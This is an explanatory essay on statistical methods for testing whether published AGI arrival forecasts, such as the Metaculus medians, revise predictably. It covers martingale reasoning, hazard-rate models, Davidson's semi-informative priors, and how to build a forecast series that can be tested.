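# Testing AGI Timeline Forecasts for Predictable Revisions

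## Why a rational forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published estimates of when it will arrive, and so have the members of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions into one community forecast. In the early 2020s these estimates moved much closer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, the Metaculus median put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, and by December 2024 it stood at 2031. (Metaculus counts a system as AGI if it meets four conditions, robotic skills among them, so its AGI is not quite the AGI of the rough definition above.)

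This record is puzzling because a forecast should already reflect whatever the forecaster can see coming. If Metaculus members could see in 2020 that they would soon forecast 2031, they should have forecast it then. Some observers conclude that forecasters learn too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected less. Others suspect that hype swayed the forecasters. If either explanation is right, an alert observer could have predicted which way the forecasts would move next. Judging whether that is so requires an exact account of what a rational forecaster can and cannot foresee about their own future opinions.

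### One forecast and one piece of evidence

In elementary probability, your present belief must equal the average of your possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and presented it as the general law behind the maxim that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Statisticians call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations (LessWrong reference entry, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*).

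Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by the end of 2040, and let E be some result that the forecaster may or may not see. Then

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is today's belief. The right side contains the two beliefs the forecaster could hold after looking, each multiplied by the chance of coming to hold it. The only assumption from outside probability theory is that a forecaster who sees E will in fact move to P(H | E). Philosophers call this conditionalizing on the evidence.

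Now take a forecaster who puts 30% on H. Next month a laboratory will publish the results of a hard test of whether AI systems can run long research projects unaided. A pass would take the forecaster to 60% and a fail to 20%. How likely must they think a pass is? Call the chance q. The rule requires

0.60q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.30

so 0.40q = 0.10, and q is 25%. No other figure will do. Somebody who accepts the 30%, the 60% and the 20%, and who also thinks a pass as likely as not, expects to believe 40% next month while believing 30% today. One of those four numbers has to change, though the rule leaves open which. Perhaps 30% is too low. Perhaps a pass would deserve less than 60%, or is less likely than it seemed.

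This forecaster is 75% sure of revising downwards, so the direction of the revision is quite predictable, but the forecaster can still be rational. A rational forecaster's revisions are "unpredictable" in the sense that the forecaster expects them to average zero. Here, a 25% chance of gaining 30 points exactly offsets a 75% chance of losing 10.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee complained in 1631 that the courts took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches dissemble. A forecaster would make the same mistake by reading an impressive new model as a sign that AGI is near, and a disappointing one as a sign that the laboratories are hiding their best work and AGI is near anyway. Anyone who would raise their probability of near-term AGI if a model passed a test has to lower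 it if the model fails.

### Many revisions

Forecasters revise again and again, and the rule applies at every step. Write p(t) for the probability that a forecaster gives to H at time t. Then

E[ p(t+1) | everything known at t ] = p(t)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Because the property holds at every revision, a rational person expects their forecast in ten years to be, on average, the same as it is today. A revision also cannot correlate with anything the forecaster already knew, including their own earlier revisions. If one upward revision reliably predicted another, the forecaster would have used that information to make the first revision larger.

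An AGI forecast is a distribution over dates. On one 2025 reading of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the community gave a 25% chance of arrival by late November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, and left 1.4% for dates after 2199. The median, July 2032, is the date that gets into headlines, but the rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. Any fixed date will do, and p is the probability the forecast gives for it.

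The median arrival date, which people often quote, can change predictably even when the forecaster is rational. Suppose a forecaster gives 51% to arrival in 2030 and 49% to arrival in 2060. New evidence will, with equal chances, raise the 51% to 71% or cut it to 31%, so the expected probability remains 51%, as it should. But the median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2060, so its expected value is 2045, fifteen years later than today's median. The mean date would have no predictable revision, but anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving has no finite mean date. A drifting median is therefore a reason to check the forecaster's probabilities for fixed dates.

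### Trusting your future self

Philosophers reached the same rule by asking how far people should trust their own later opinions. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, published what he called the Reflection principle in 1984. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, restated it for people whose opinions may be vague. In this version, a person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions they think they may hold later. His example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and updates overnight for the eight o'clock bulletin. Suppose somebody studies the forecaster's manual and discovers that every possible run of overnight data leads to a morning figure below 20%. Something is then wrong with the manual, whether or not it rains.

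For people with exact probabilities the principle takes a sharper form:

P(A | p(t) = x) = x

Here p(t) is the probability that one will give to A at the later time t. Supposing that tomorrow morning I will be 20% confident of rain, I should be 20% confident of it now. Averaging over the possible values of x recovers conservation of expected evidence. Van Fraassen credits the statistician Michael Goldstein with essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle.

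In earlier work, van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. A forecaster who is at 50% today and certain to be at 20% tomorrow will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, then sell it back in the morning for 20 cents, losing 30 cents whether or not it rains. By 1995 he no longer wanted to rely on betting. He argued instead that it is unprofessional for forecasters to keep issuing the evening figure as their best estimate when they know their own procedures will give a different one by morning.

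Reflection also requires less of people than Yudkowsky's derivation does. Anyone who always conditionalizes satisfies it, because today's probability is then a weighted average of the possible later ones. But van Fraassen does not think that rationality requires people to change their minds only in that way, and the practice of AGI forecasters fits his view. They rebuild their models, lose arguments, and decide that they had misread a definition. Little of this looks like conditionalizing on a proposition E, but they are still open to the same embarrassment as the weather forecaster.

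Some exceptions involve memory. William Talbott pointed out that I may be certain today that I ate a croissant for breakfast, while knowing that in a year I will have forgotten and will think it unlikely that I ate one that day. That is clearly no reason to doubt it now. Van Fraassen replies that in a year a sensible person will have a view about how often they used to eat croissants but no definite view about that morning, and an opinion that vague doesn't conflict with today's certainty. This reply works only if the later self declines to give a probability for that morning. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) proposes a repair without that requirement. I should treat my future self as an expert adviser, and believe what I expect that adviser would believe if they also had the evidence that I have now and they have lost.

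The other kind involves judgement. Ulysses knows that when he hears the sirens he will think he should steer for the rocks. Patrick Maher's example is a person who will feel sure, after ten drinks, that he is fit to drive. Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting Reflection to changes of mind that the person now regards as reasonable. Van Fraassen resisted this amendment and offered a dilemma instead. Either Ulysses will still be managing his own opinions, in which case he should resolve now not to let a song change them, or he will not be in control, in which case what he says is not really his opinion. The practical advice is the same on both accounts, and Spohn (2023) treats it as well known by now that the principle holds only under restrictions.

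Forgetting evidence hardly matters for AGI forecasts, since forecasters can write their reasons down, but foreseeable lapses in judgment matter a good deal. A forecaster who expects to overreact to the next impressive product launch has no reason to change their forecast in advance. If they then overreact, they will have foreseen the revision, but the mistake will be in the later forecast. So predictable revisions show that something has gone wrong without showing that the early forecasts were wrong.

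### If you expect to update, update now

The best-known application of this idea to AI concerns risk rather than dates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that people, himself included, grew more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even when they had fully expected one. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that people who expect their worry to grow in this way should worry more now.

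His main example is a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. In practice, people answer such questions by gut feeling, and a hypothetical model doesn't feel very frightening. The same person guesses that a scary GPT-6 would put their estimate at only 20%, and reports an overall figure of 18%. When the model turns out to be scary smart, as they expected, their estimate jumps to 50%. They already had the information to predict this change, but they had not asked themselves how they would react once the model arrived.

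Carlsmith uses his own forecasts as an example. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070, alongside a 65% estimate that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these implied that if he saw such AI exist, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8%. On reflection he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

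The argument largely carries over to arrival dates. Someone who thought in 2020 that language models would probably keep improving as they grew, and who would have moved their AGI date earlier once that happened, should have moved it in 2020. A forecaster who was surprised by the improvement did not need to revise early. The dispute about the shortening of AGI forecasts depends on which kind of forecaster made them, and this cannot be determined from the forecasts alone.

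The advice to update now rather than predictably later is easy to overdo. Carlsmith describes someone who has gradually become 95% confident of an election result, reads a tweet urging people to update all the way, and goes to 100% to avoid a predictable update later. But a forecast should match the average of the forecaster's possible future beliefs, and 95% may already be that average. The advice also depends on trusting your later self. A person with a flying phobia knows they will think a crash is much more likely once they are on board, but they should not adopt that estimate before boarding. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more of it. That seems right as a default, but it is a judgement about oneself that doesn't follow from any theorem.

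He also thinks people should drop last year's figure if it now looks silly, even if the jump makes them look like they were poor Bayesians. People rarely work out how they expect their own forecasts to change. Someone asked for the probability that a potato becomes the next president might say one in 10^50, then one in 10^40 a moment later. Taken literally, the first answer implies that such a large revision was almost impossible, but they had never thought about how their answer might change. Some revisions to AGI forecasts may look predictable for the same reason, because the first number was one that somebody produced when an interviewer wanted one.

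### What a rational forecaster's record may look like

According to Carlsmith, the chance that a rational forecaster's probability will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x. Suppose that p is today's probability and q is the chance that it will ever reach x times p. If we freeze the forecast when it reaches that level, its expected value is at least q × x × p. Since that cannot exceed p, q cannot exceed 1/x. For example, suppose that a forecaster in 2020, with a median fifty years away, gave 10% to AGI by 2031. Their own probabilities implied at most a one-in-five chance that they would ever reach 50%. Reaching it would be surprising, but events with a one-in-five chance happen often.

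Repeated swings are much harder to reconcile with rational forecasting. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated the chance that a rational forecaster would go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance and each fall at most a 7/8 chance, so the chance of all ten round trips is at most about half a percent.

A forecast can climb steadily without the forecaster having made a mistake. Suppose that AGI will arrive by 2040 and that the forecaster at 30% is awaiting the laboratory test. The chance of a pass is then 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.30, or 50%, rather than the 25% the forecaster assigned, and the average forecast after the test is 40%. Evidence tends to favour the truth, so if AGI is coming by 2040, even perfect forecasters will on average drift towards it. If it is not, they will on average drift the other way, in this example to just under 26%. The rule that revisions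 average to zero holds under the forecaster's own uncertainty. Somebody who knows more, such as a laboratory insider or a reader ten years later, can often predict the direction of revisions even when the forecaster has missed nothing.

Long runs of revisions in one direction need not be rare either. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30%, and each month the forecast either rises 2 points, with probability 5/6, or falls 10 points, with probability 1/6. The expected change is zero every month, but the chance of ten rises in a row, which would take the forecast to 50%, is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. For a second forecaster who also starts at 30%, but whose rises and falls are both 2 points and equally likely, the chance is about one in a thousand. If both forecasts do rise ten times in a row, their records will be identical, because a chart of past forecasts doesn't show the size of falls that could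 have happened but didn't.

A trend in revisions therefore doesn't prove by itself that forecasters were irrational. Adding more forecasters strengthens the evidence less than their number suggests, because people who read the same news in the same years tend to revise in the same direction. Showing that the forecasters of 2020 were irrational requires identifying information they had at the time that predicted the direction of their later revisions.

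## What the forecast should do when nothing happens

Each year that passes without AGI is evidence about when it will arrive. A forecaster who in 2020 gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2025 learned in 2025 that it had not arrived, and had to spread that 10% over later dates. If they learned nothing else, their whole forecast should have moved later, and anyone could have predicted that direction.

Revisions can still average to zero, because the average includes futures in which AGI arrives and the probability goes to 100%. But every published series of AGI forecasts comes from a world where AGI has not yet arrived, and in that world a rational forecast should, on average, move later. A test that treats "no change" as the rational baseline would wrongly count that shift as a forecasting error. It would also understate how much news it takes to justify a move to earlier dates.

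### The two formulas

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to AGI by some fixed date and probability q to AGI by an earlier date, and the earlier date passes without AGI. AGI can now meet the fixed date only by arriving between the two, and the forecaster had given that a chance of p − q. They had given 1 − q to getting this far without AGI. By the definition of conditional probability,

new p = (p − q) / (1 − q)

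For the median, write F(d) for the probability that the old forecast gave to arrival by date d. The new median is the date at which (F(d) − q) / (1 − q) equals one half, so

F(new median) = (1 + q) / 2

With p at 50% and q at 10%, the probability falls to 40/90, or 44%, and the new median is the old 55th percentile.

The 2025 Metaculus reading in the previous section gave a 25% chance of AGI by late November 2027 and 50% by July 2032. If November 2027 passes with no AGI and no other news, the community's probability for July 2032 should fall to 25/75, or one third. Its median should move to the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast, which lies somewhere between July 2032 and December 2041. If the old forecast spread its probability evenly between those dates, the new median would be in early 2037, so two or three years without news would move it back by more than four years.

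Counting the futures in which AGI arrives brings the average back to p:

q × 100% + (1 − q) × (p − q) / (1 − q) = p

In the example with round numbers, 10% × 100% + 90% × 44.4% = 50%.

The formula for p also holds on average for years that are full of news. If AGI has not arrived by the end of the year, a rational forecaster may end up above or below (p − q) / (1 − q), depending on what they learned, but in advance they expect those outcomes to average exactly that value. A tester can therefore use the no-news value as the baseline for every year, including years with news, and ask whether anyone could have predicted the gaps between it and the actual forecasts. The same is not necessarily true of the median, which may not average out to its no-news value.

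### Three forecasters and five uneventful years

How far the median slips depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in the next short interval, given that it hasn't arrived yet, expressed as a rate per year. For example, three people might make forecasts at the start of 2020 and then see five years pass without AGI or any other news.

At the start of 2020, one forecaster thinks the hazard is 5% a year and will stay there. Their probability that AGI has still not arrived after t years is e^(−0.05t), which reaches one half after 13.9 years, so their median arrival date is late 2033. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2025, they still put the hazard at 5% a year and the median is still 13.9 years away, so the median date moves five years later, to late 2038.

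Another forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2020 and 2060 and thinks every date in that range is equally likely, so their median is 2040. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2025, they spread their probability evenly over the remaining 35 years, and the median moves to the middle of 2042. But the median is now 17.5 years away rather than 20.

The last person also thinks the hazard is constant, but doesn't know its value. AGI might be fairly easy, with a high hazard, or very hard, with a low one, and each year without it makes the high values less credible. If their beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5% a year, their probability of no AGI after t years is 20/(20 + t), and their expected hazard at that point is 1/(20 + t). Their median starts at 2040. By 2025 the expected hazard has dropped to 4% and the median wait has grown to 25 years, which moves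 the median to 2050.

| Forecast made in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2025 | Hazard, 2020 and 2025 | Median, 2020 and 2025 | Probability of AGI by 2040, 2020 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 22.1% | 5%, 5% | 2033.9, 2038.9 | 63.2%, 52.8% |
| Uniform, 2020–2060 | 12.5% | 2.5%, 2.9% | 2040, 2042.5 | 50%, 42.9% |
| Uncertain hazard | 20% | 5%, 4% | 2040, 2050 | 50%, 37.5% |

A short rule covers all three. While AGI fails to arrive,

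years the median slips per year = hazard now / hazard at the median

Each year without AGI, the median slips by today's hazard divided by the hazard at the median. (The median has to move past half as much probability as has just expired, but the chance of reaching it without AGI is also one half, so the halves cancel.) For the uniform forecaster, the hazard rises from 2.5% in 2020 to 5% in 2040, so the median slips six months a year. For the person with the uncertain hazard, it falls from 5% to 2.5% over the same period, so the median slips two years a year. An uneventful year shortens the forecast wait only for someone who expects the hazard at their median to be higher than it is today. People who think that research and investment are building towards AGI usually expect this.

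The median alone doesn't determine the baseline. Without any news, someone who gave a median of 2040 in 2020 could rationally have moved it to 2042.5 or 2050 by 2025, or to 2045 if they believed in a constant hazard of about 3.5% a year.

Forecasters also don't always become more certain as time passes. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles shrinks from 20 to 17.5 years for the uniform forecaster, stays at 22 years under the constant hazard, and grows from 53 to 67 years under the uncertain hazard. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for automated coding. The group replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if later dates came to look more likely, because it would spread over more years in the tail.

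### Which numbers should average out

The constant-hazard forecaster shows which of these numbers should stay the same on average. In 2020 they put AGI by 2040 at 63.2%. There is a 22.1% chance that AGI arrives by 2025, which would take this to 100%, and a 77.9% chance that it doesn't, which would take it to 52.8%. Then

0.221 × 100% + 0.779 × 52.8% = 63.2%

The expected arrival date also averages out to its starting value. It starts at 2040, twenty years away, because the average wait under a constant hazard is one divided by the hazard. If AGI arrives within the five years, the average arrival date is about 2022.4. If it doesn't, the expected date moves to 2045. The average of these two dates, weighted by their probabilities, is 2040.

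However, forecasts that allow for AGI never arriving have no finite expected date. The person with the uncertain hazard is certain that AGI will arrive eventually, but their forecast has such a long tail that it has no finite expected date either. In practice, people mostly quote medians. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* lists Metaculus and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, among the sources that define their figures as medians.

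Even with arrivals counted, the constant-hazard forecaster's median drifts predictably, as the previous section described. In 2020 the median is 2033.9. In 2025 it will be 2038.9 if AGI has not arrived, and otherwise it will be the date when AGI arrived. The average over these outcomes is 2035.2, more than a year later than the 2020 median. The median number of years remaining also changes on average, because it is counted from a later date. It is 13.9 years in 2020 and averages 10.8 years in 2025 if an arrival counts as a wait of zero.

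Forecasters who know that their median will probably slip as time passes without AGI have no reason to move it now. The slip happens only if AGI fails to arrive, and today's forecast already allows for that. If they pushed the date back in advance, they would count the non-arrival before it happened and then have to count it again. In the discussion *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines*, one commenter considered extrapolating from such a slip, having expected AGI by about 2025 when writing in 2015 and later given a median around 2030.

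### A model built on failed years

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), based a forecast largely on the fact that AGI had not arrived. The report defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Davidson imagines somebody who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and hears each year how much labour and computing power the field is using and that AGI does not exist yet. He asks what this person should believe by 2021.

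Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with a constant but unknown chance of happening. Under this rule, after n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is far too high for an ambitious project.

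Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N, and a number v of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failure lowers that chance. After n failures the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

A large v suits someone confident about how hard AGI is. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the annual chance of AGI starts at 1/100. A hundred years without AGI reduce it to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. As v grows without limit, the hazard becomes constant.

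Davidson prefers v = 1. The chance of no AGI in the first t trials is then (N − 1)/(N − 1 + t), and setting N to 21 gives 20/(20 + t), the forecast of the person with the uncertain hazard. Davidson's central first-year chance is much lower, at 1/300. Somebody who adopted it in 1956 would have had a median of about 2255. By 2020, the years without AGI would have moved their median to about 2383, but lowered their chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. The drop is small because someone who starts at 1/300 already expects many years without AGI. Davidson concludes that the absence of AGI so far is not a strong reason to think it unlikely by 2036. Within this framework, anyone who gave AGI by 2036 much less than a 5% chance must have thought before research began that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

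A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in total researcher-years, or a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. When researcher-years or computing power grow quickly, one year contains many trials, so the chance of AGI per year can rise while the chance per trial falls. With Davidson's central inputs, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if trials are defined by calendar years, 8% by researcher-years and 15% by computing power. The overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. It comes from a mixture of such models that starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. Each failed trial shifts weight away from the models that assign a high probability to early AGI and increases the weight on impossibility.

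This is about as careful a model of the response to failure alone as one could ask for. Davidson presents it as a starting point and says that it leaves out evidence about how close AGI is, which some people consider the most important kind. Davidson thought this omission made the near-term probabilities too high, since the AI systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success per trial starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. A forecaster using such a model would judge AGI to be getting closer during the early uneventful years and further away during the later ones.

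How fast the date should recede depends on what the forecaster knows about time scales. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last from its present age. The chance that it continues for at least another Y times that age is 1/(1 + Y), which for something 20 years old is 20/(20 + t) again. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, found flaws in both of the usual derivations and argued that the rule should only be used for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. An earlier critique with the same main title applied the rule to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, and got a one-in-twenty chance that it would keep publishing for more than another 2,337 years. Likewise, the person with the uncertain hazard gives AGI a one-in-six chance of taking more than a century. A forecaster with a definite time scale,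 such as the date when computing power will reach some threshold, has no reason to let the date recede so quickly.

### "Always N years away"

A common complaint about AI forecasts is that human-level AI is always the same distance away. In the version that Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined, the distance is fifteen to twenty-five years. That is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, and far enough that nobody can prove them wrong during their present career. Of the 95 dated predictions in the database, which went back to 1950, 34 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala took this clustering as weak evidence for the complaint. (They also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but that result came from a misread spreadsheet column, as AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* explains and both of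 them accept.)

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, also checked whether the predicted distance to AI had changed over time. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI. Predictions from before and after 2000 have very similar distributions, although the six from before 1980 were more optimistic. This suggests that people may not be using information about the world, which had changed a good deal. AI Impacts points out that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because some reasonable forecasts also look the same after time has passed.

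For example, under a constant hazard of 3.5% a year, the median forecast in 2020 is that AGI is twenty years away, and it is still twenty years away in 2030 and 2040 if AGI hasn't arrived. Similarly, a radioactive atom's expected remaining life does not get shorter while you wait.

Looking only at predictions that have already failed adds a selection bias. A prediction made in 2000 that AI would arrive within ten years has had time to fail, but one that allowed fifty years has not. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions resembled the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably had similar flaws. AI Impacts objects that the failed predictions are disproportionately early and short-range, so their resemblance to the whole set suggests, if anything, that the later predictions were different.

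A fixed N can be suspicious if it conflicts with the forecaster's own stated range. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 is nearly certain that AGI will take between 15 and 25 years. They have put almost no probability on arrival before 2035, so ten years without AGI should leave their expected date at about 2040, which is then ten years away. If in 2030 they say that AGI is still twenty years away, and cannot point to any bad news, they have contradicted their earlier forecast.

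Repeating the same forecast for decades is also a reason to doubt it. Under a constant hazard with a twenty-year median, the chance of no AGI between 1956 and 2020 is about 11%. That doesn't by itself discredit the forecast, but anyone who was unsure of the hazard in 1956 should have lowered their estimate of it over those 64 years, which would have increased their N. Only a forecaster who had been very sure of the hazard could have kept N fixed, and it is hard to see what would have justified that confidence.

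Short-range predictions can fail this test much sooner. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about imminent AGI, accuses the entrepreneur Elon Musk of quietly pushing back the date. Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) reports that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which is a different milestone. If "probably" meant a 50% chance, with a constant hazard, the chance of reaching the second prediction without AGI was nearly 40%, so a single slip proves little. Three such slips in a row would have a chance of only about 5%. Bad luck is also a much weaker excuse for someone who was 95% sure of the first date.

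The clearest sign of a problem would be a forecast of N years that doesn't change with evidence the forecaster considers relevant. Someone who thinks that computing power drives AI progress should bring their date forward when computing power grows faster than they expected, and push it back when growth stalls. If they say "twenty years" in both cases, they aren't deriving the number from their theory.

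Recent forecasts do not have a fixed N. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, a prominent forecast from the early 2020s that centred on the 2050s. Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022, and the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The predicted time left until AGI has shrunk much faster than it would have from the passage of time alone.

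### No AGI is different from slow progress

A year without AGI and a year of disappointing progress both push forecast dates back, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gives 50% to AGI by 2040 but only 1% to AGI by 2025. Five years without AGI should, by itself, lower the 50% to 49.5%. Suppose they also thought it 60% likely that, even without AGI, some AI system would be doing an ordinary office job unaided by 2025. They would move to 59.5% if this happened and to 34.5% if it didn't, and the average weighted by probability is 49.5%, as it should be. If no AI system can do the job by 2025, the forecaster is right to drop 15.5 points, even though it may look to an outsider as if nothing has happened. Half a point of that drop comes from the absence of AGI, and the other fifteen come from the absence of the expected milestone.

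A published revision shows the same difference. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The passage of time alone would explain this cut only if the researcher had given about a 12% chance to full automation in roughly the first eight months of 2025. If the figure was 1%, which seems more plausible, the passage of time explains a fall from 25% to only 24.2%. The rest was a response to news. Progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but the researcher had thought a much faster year quite likely. Above-average progress can therefore be a good reason to move a forecast later if the forecaster had expected it might be faster still.

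Published dates mix these two effects. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows forecasters moving their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and the Metaculus median moved about two years later during 2025. A constant hazard would have produced about one year of that shift without any news. The two effects can also oppose each other, as when the unexpectedly fast progress that Todd found pushed dates earlier while the passage of time pushed them later.

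An uneventful year should also lower a forecast more when the forecaster expects AGI sooner. Consider a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard and whose median is 50 years away, as the Metaculus median was in 2020. After one uneventful year, their probability of AGI by that median date should fall from 50% to 49.3%. If the median is only two years away, it should fall from 50% to 29%. A tester can almost ignore this effect when judging forecasts from 2020, but not when judging people who now expect AGI within a few years.

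## Building a series of forecasts that can be tested

Testing whether revisions were predictable requires a list of revisions, but published AGI forecasts rarely come in that form. They are often medians, they define the forecasted event differently, and some are months old when published. Converting them into a series carelessly can make rational forecasters appear to update too slowly or overreact.

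### Fix the event

The rule that revisions average to zero applies to repeated forecasts of the same event. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, study how forecasts should change as a future date approaches, and they stress that the target must stay the same while the forecaster's information changes. In a series of AGI forecasts, changing the definition of AGI changes the target. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance by 2040 to AI that can do most office work, and 35% to AI that can do both most office work and most manual work. If they published the 50% last year and the 35% this year, a chart of these forecasts would show a 15-point fall even though they haven't changed their mind.

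The best definition of AGI for testing is usually the one whose wording has gone unchanged the longest, even if another captures the idea better. Metaculus administrators may clarify a question while it is open, so a tester should save the wording along with each forecast. When a forecaster switches definitions, as the AI Futures Project did, the tester can calculate revisions separately before and after the switch and discard the one revision that spans it. If the tester has missed a change of wording, the series will probably jump on the date of the edit, with many forecasters moving at once and no news to explain it.

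### Choose the number to follow

The best choice is the probability of AGI by a fixed date, because the martingale rule applies to it directly. Foster and Stine build their tests on the same kind of number, the probability that a quantity will fall below a fixed threshold. For AGI, the quantity is the arrival date, and the threshold might be the end of 2040.

Probabilities also have a fixed scale, from 0 to 1. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be very likely for some rational person. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be rare for a probability, but they could be common for the expected value of a quantity that could fall anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. A list of expected arrival dates therefore reveals little about whether the forecaster updated rationally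 unless they also said how uncertain they were. Medians are worse, because they can drift predictably even when the forecaster is rational.

The argument for using medians is that forecasters publish them. A tester who has only medians can describe how they moved, but should not count the movement as evidence of irrationality. Metaculus forecasts don't have this problem because the site can display the community's cumulative distribution, which gives a probability for every date.

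Which date to use depends on where the forecasts start. A forecaster in 2020 with a constant hazard and a median 50 years away gave about 7% to AGI by 2025 and 24% to AGI by 2040. The 7% has little room to fall, so its revisions will mostly be small drops, with an occasional large rise. The 24% has room to move both ways. Once this forecaster expects AGI around 2030, however, the 2040 probability may be above 80% and have little room to rise, so a long series may also need a later date. The tester should pick both dates in advance and treat their results as one piece of evidence, because probabilities for different dates move closely together.

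Testers should also avoid converting probabilities to log-odds, a common way of stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. A forecaster at 20% who is equally likely to move to 10% or 30% expects no change in their probability on average, but expects their log-odds to fall.

The revision to test is the new forecast minus the no-news value from the previous section. Suppose a forecaster said in January 2025 that AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, including 2% for 2025 itself. A year later, AGI has not arrived and the forecaster says 41%. The no-news value was 38/98, or 38.8%, so the upward revision is 2.2 points, rather than the 1-point difference between the two forecasts. The tester therefore has to record the forecaster's probability for the coming year as well as the probability for the whole period through 2040.

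### Date each forecast

Each forecast needs the date it was made, which can be months before it was published. Suppose a researcher settles on a forecast in October, a surprisingly good model comes out in November, and the forecast is published in January. If a tester uses the January date, the researcher seems to have ignored the model, and then to have reacted late when their next forecast takes it into account. If several people all seem to respond to news one publication late, the tester may have made this mistake. A recollected forecast can instead seem to anticipate news, because someone who says today, "In 2020 I would have said 2045," knows what has happened since.

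The tester must also choose the interval between forecasts, because autocorrelation tests depend on what counts as one period, as Augenblick and Rabin point out. Month-end values suit a website that updates continuously. For an individual who publishes irregularly, it is safer to use only the dates on which they gave a forecast. For example, someone who published in March 2023 and again in June 2025 made one observable revision. Copying the March figure into every month between would add 26 false revisions of zero before the real one. Irregular publication is still a weakness in the data, since people may be more likely to publish when they have changed their minds.

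### Keep stated and inferred numbers apart

Testers will often have to infer the probability they want. If a forecaster gives a median of 2040 and a 75th percentile of 2060, testers can estimate the probability of AGI by 2050 fairly reliably. A straight line between the two points gives 62.5%, and a constant hazard starting in 2020 gives 64.6%. A median alone is much less informative. In the previous section, the uniform forecaster and the person with the uncertain hazard both had a median of 2040, but their probabilities of AGI by 2060 were 100% and 67%, respectively.

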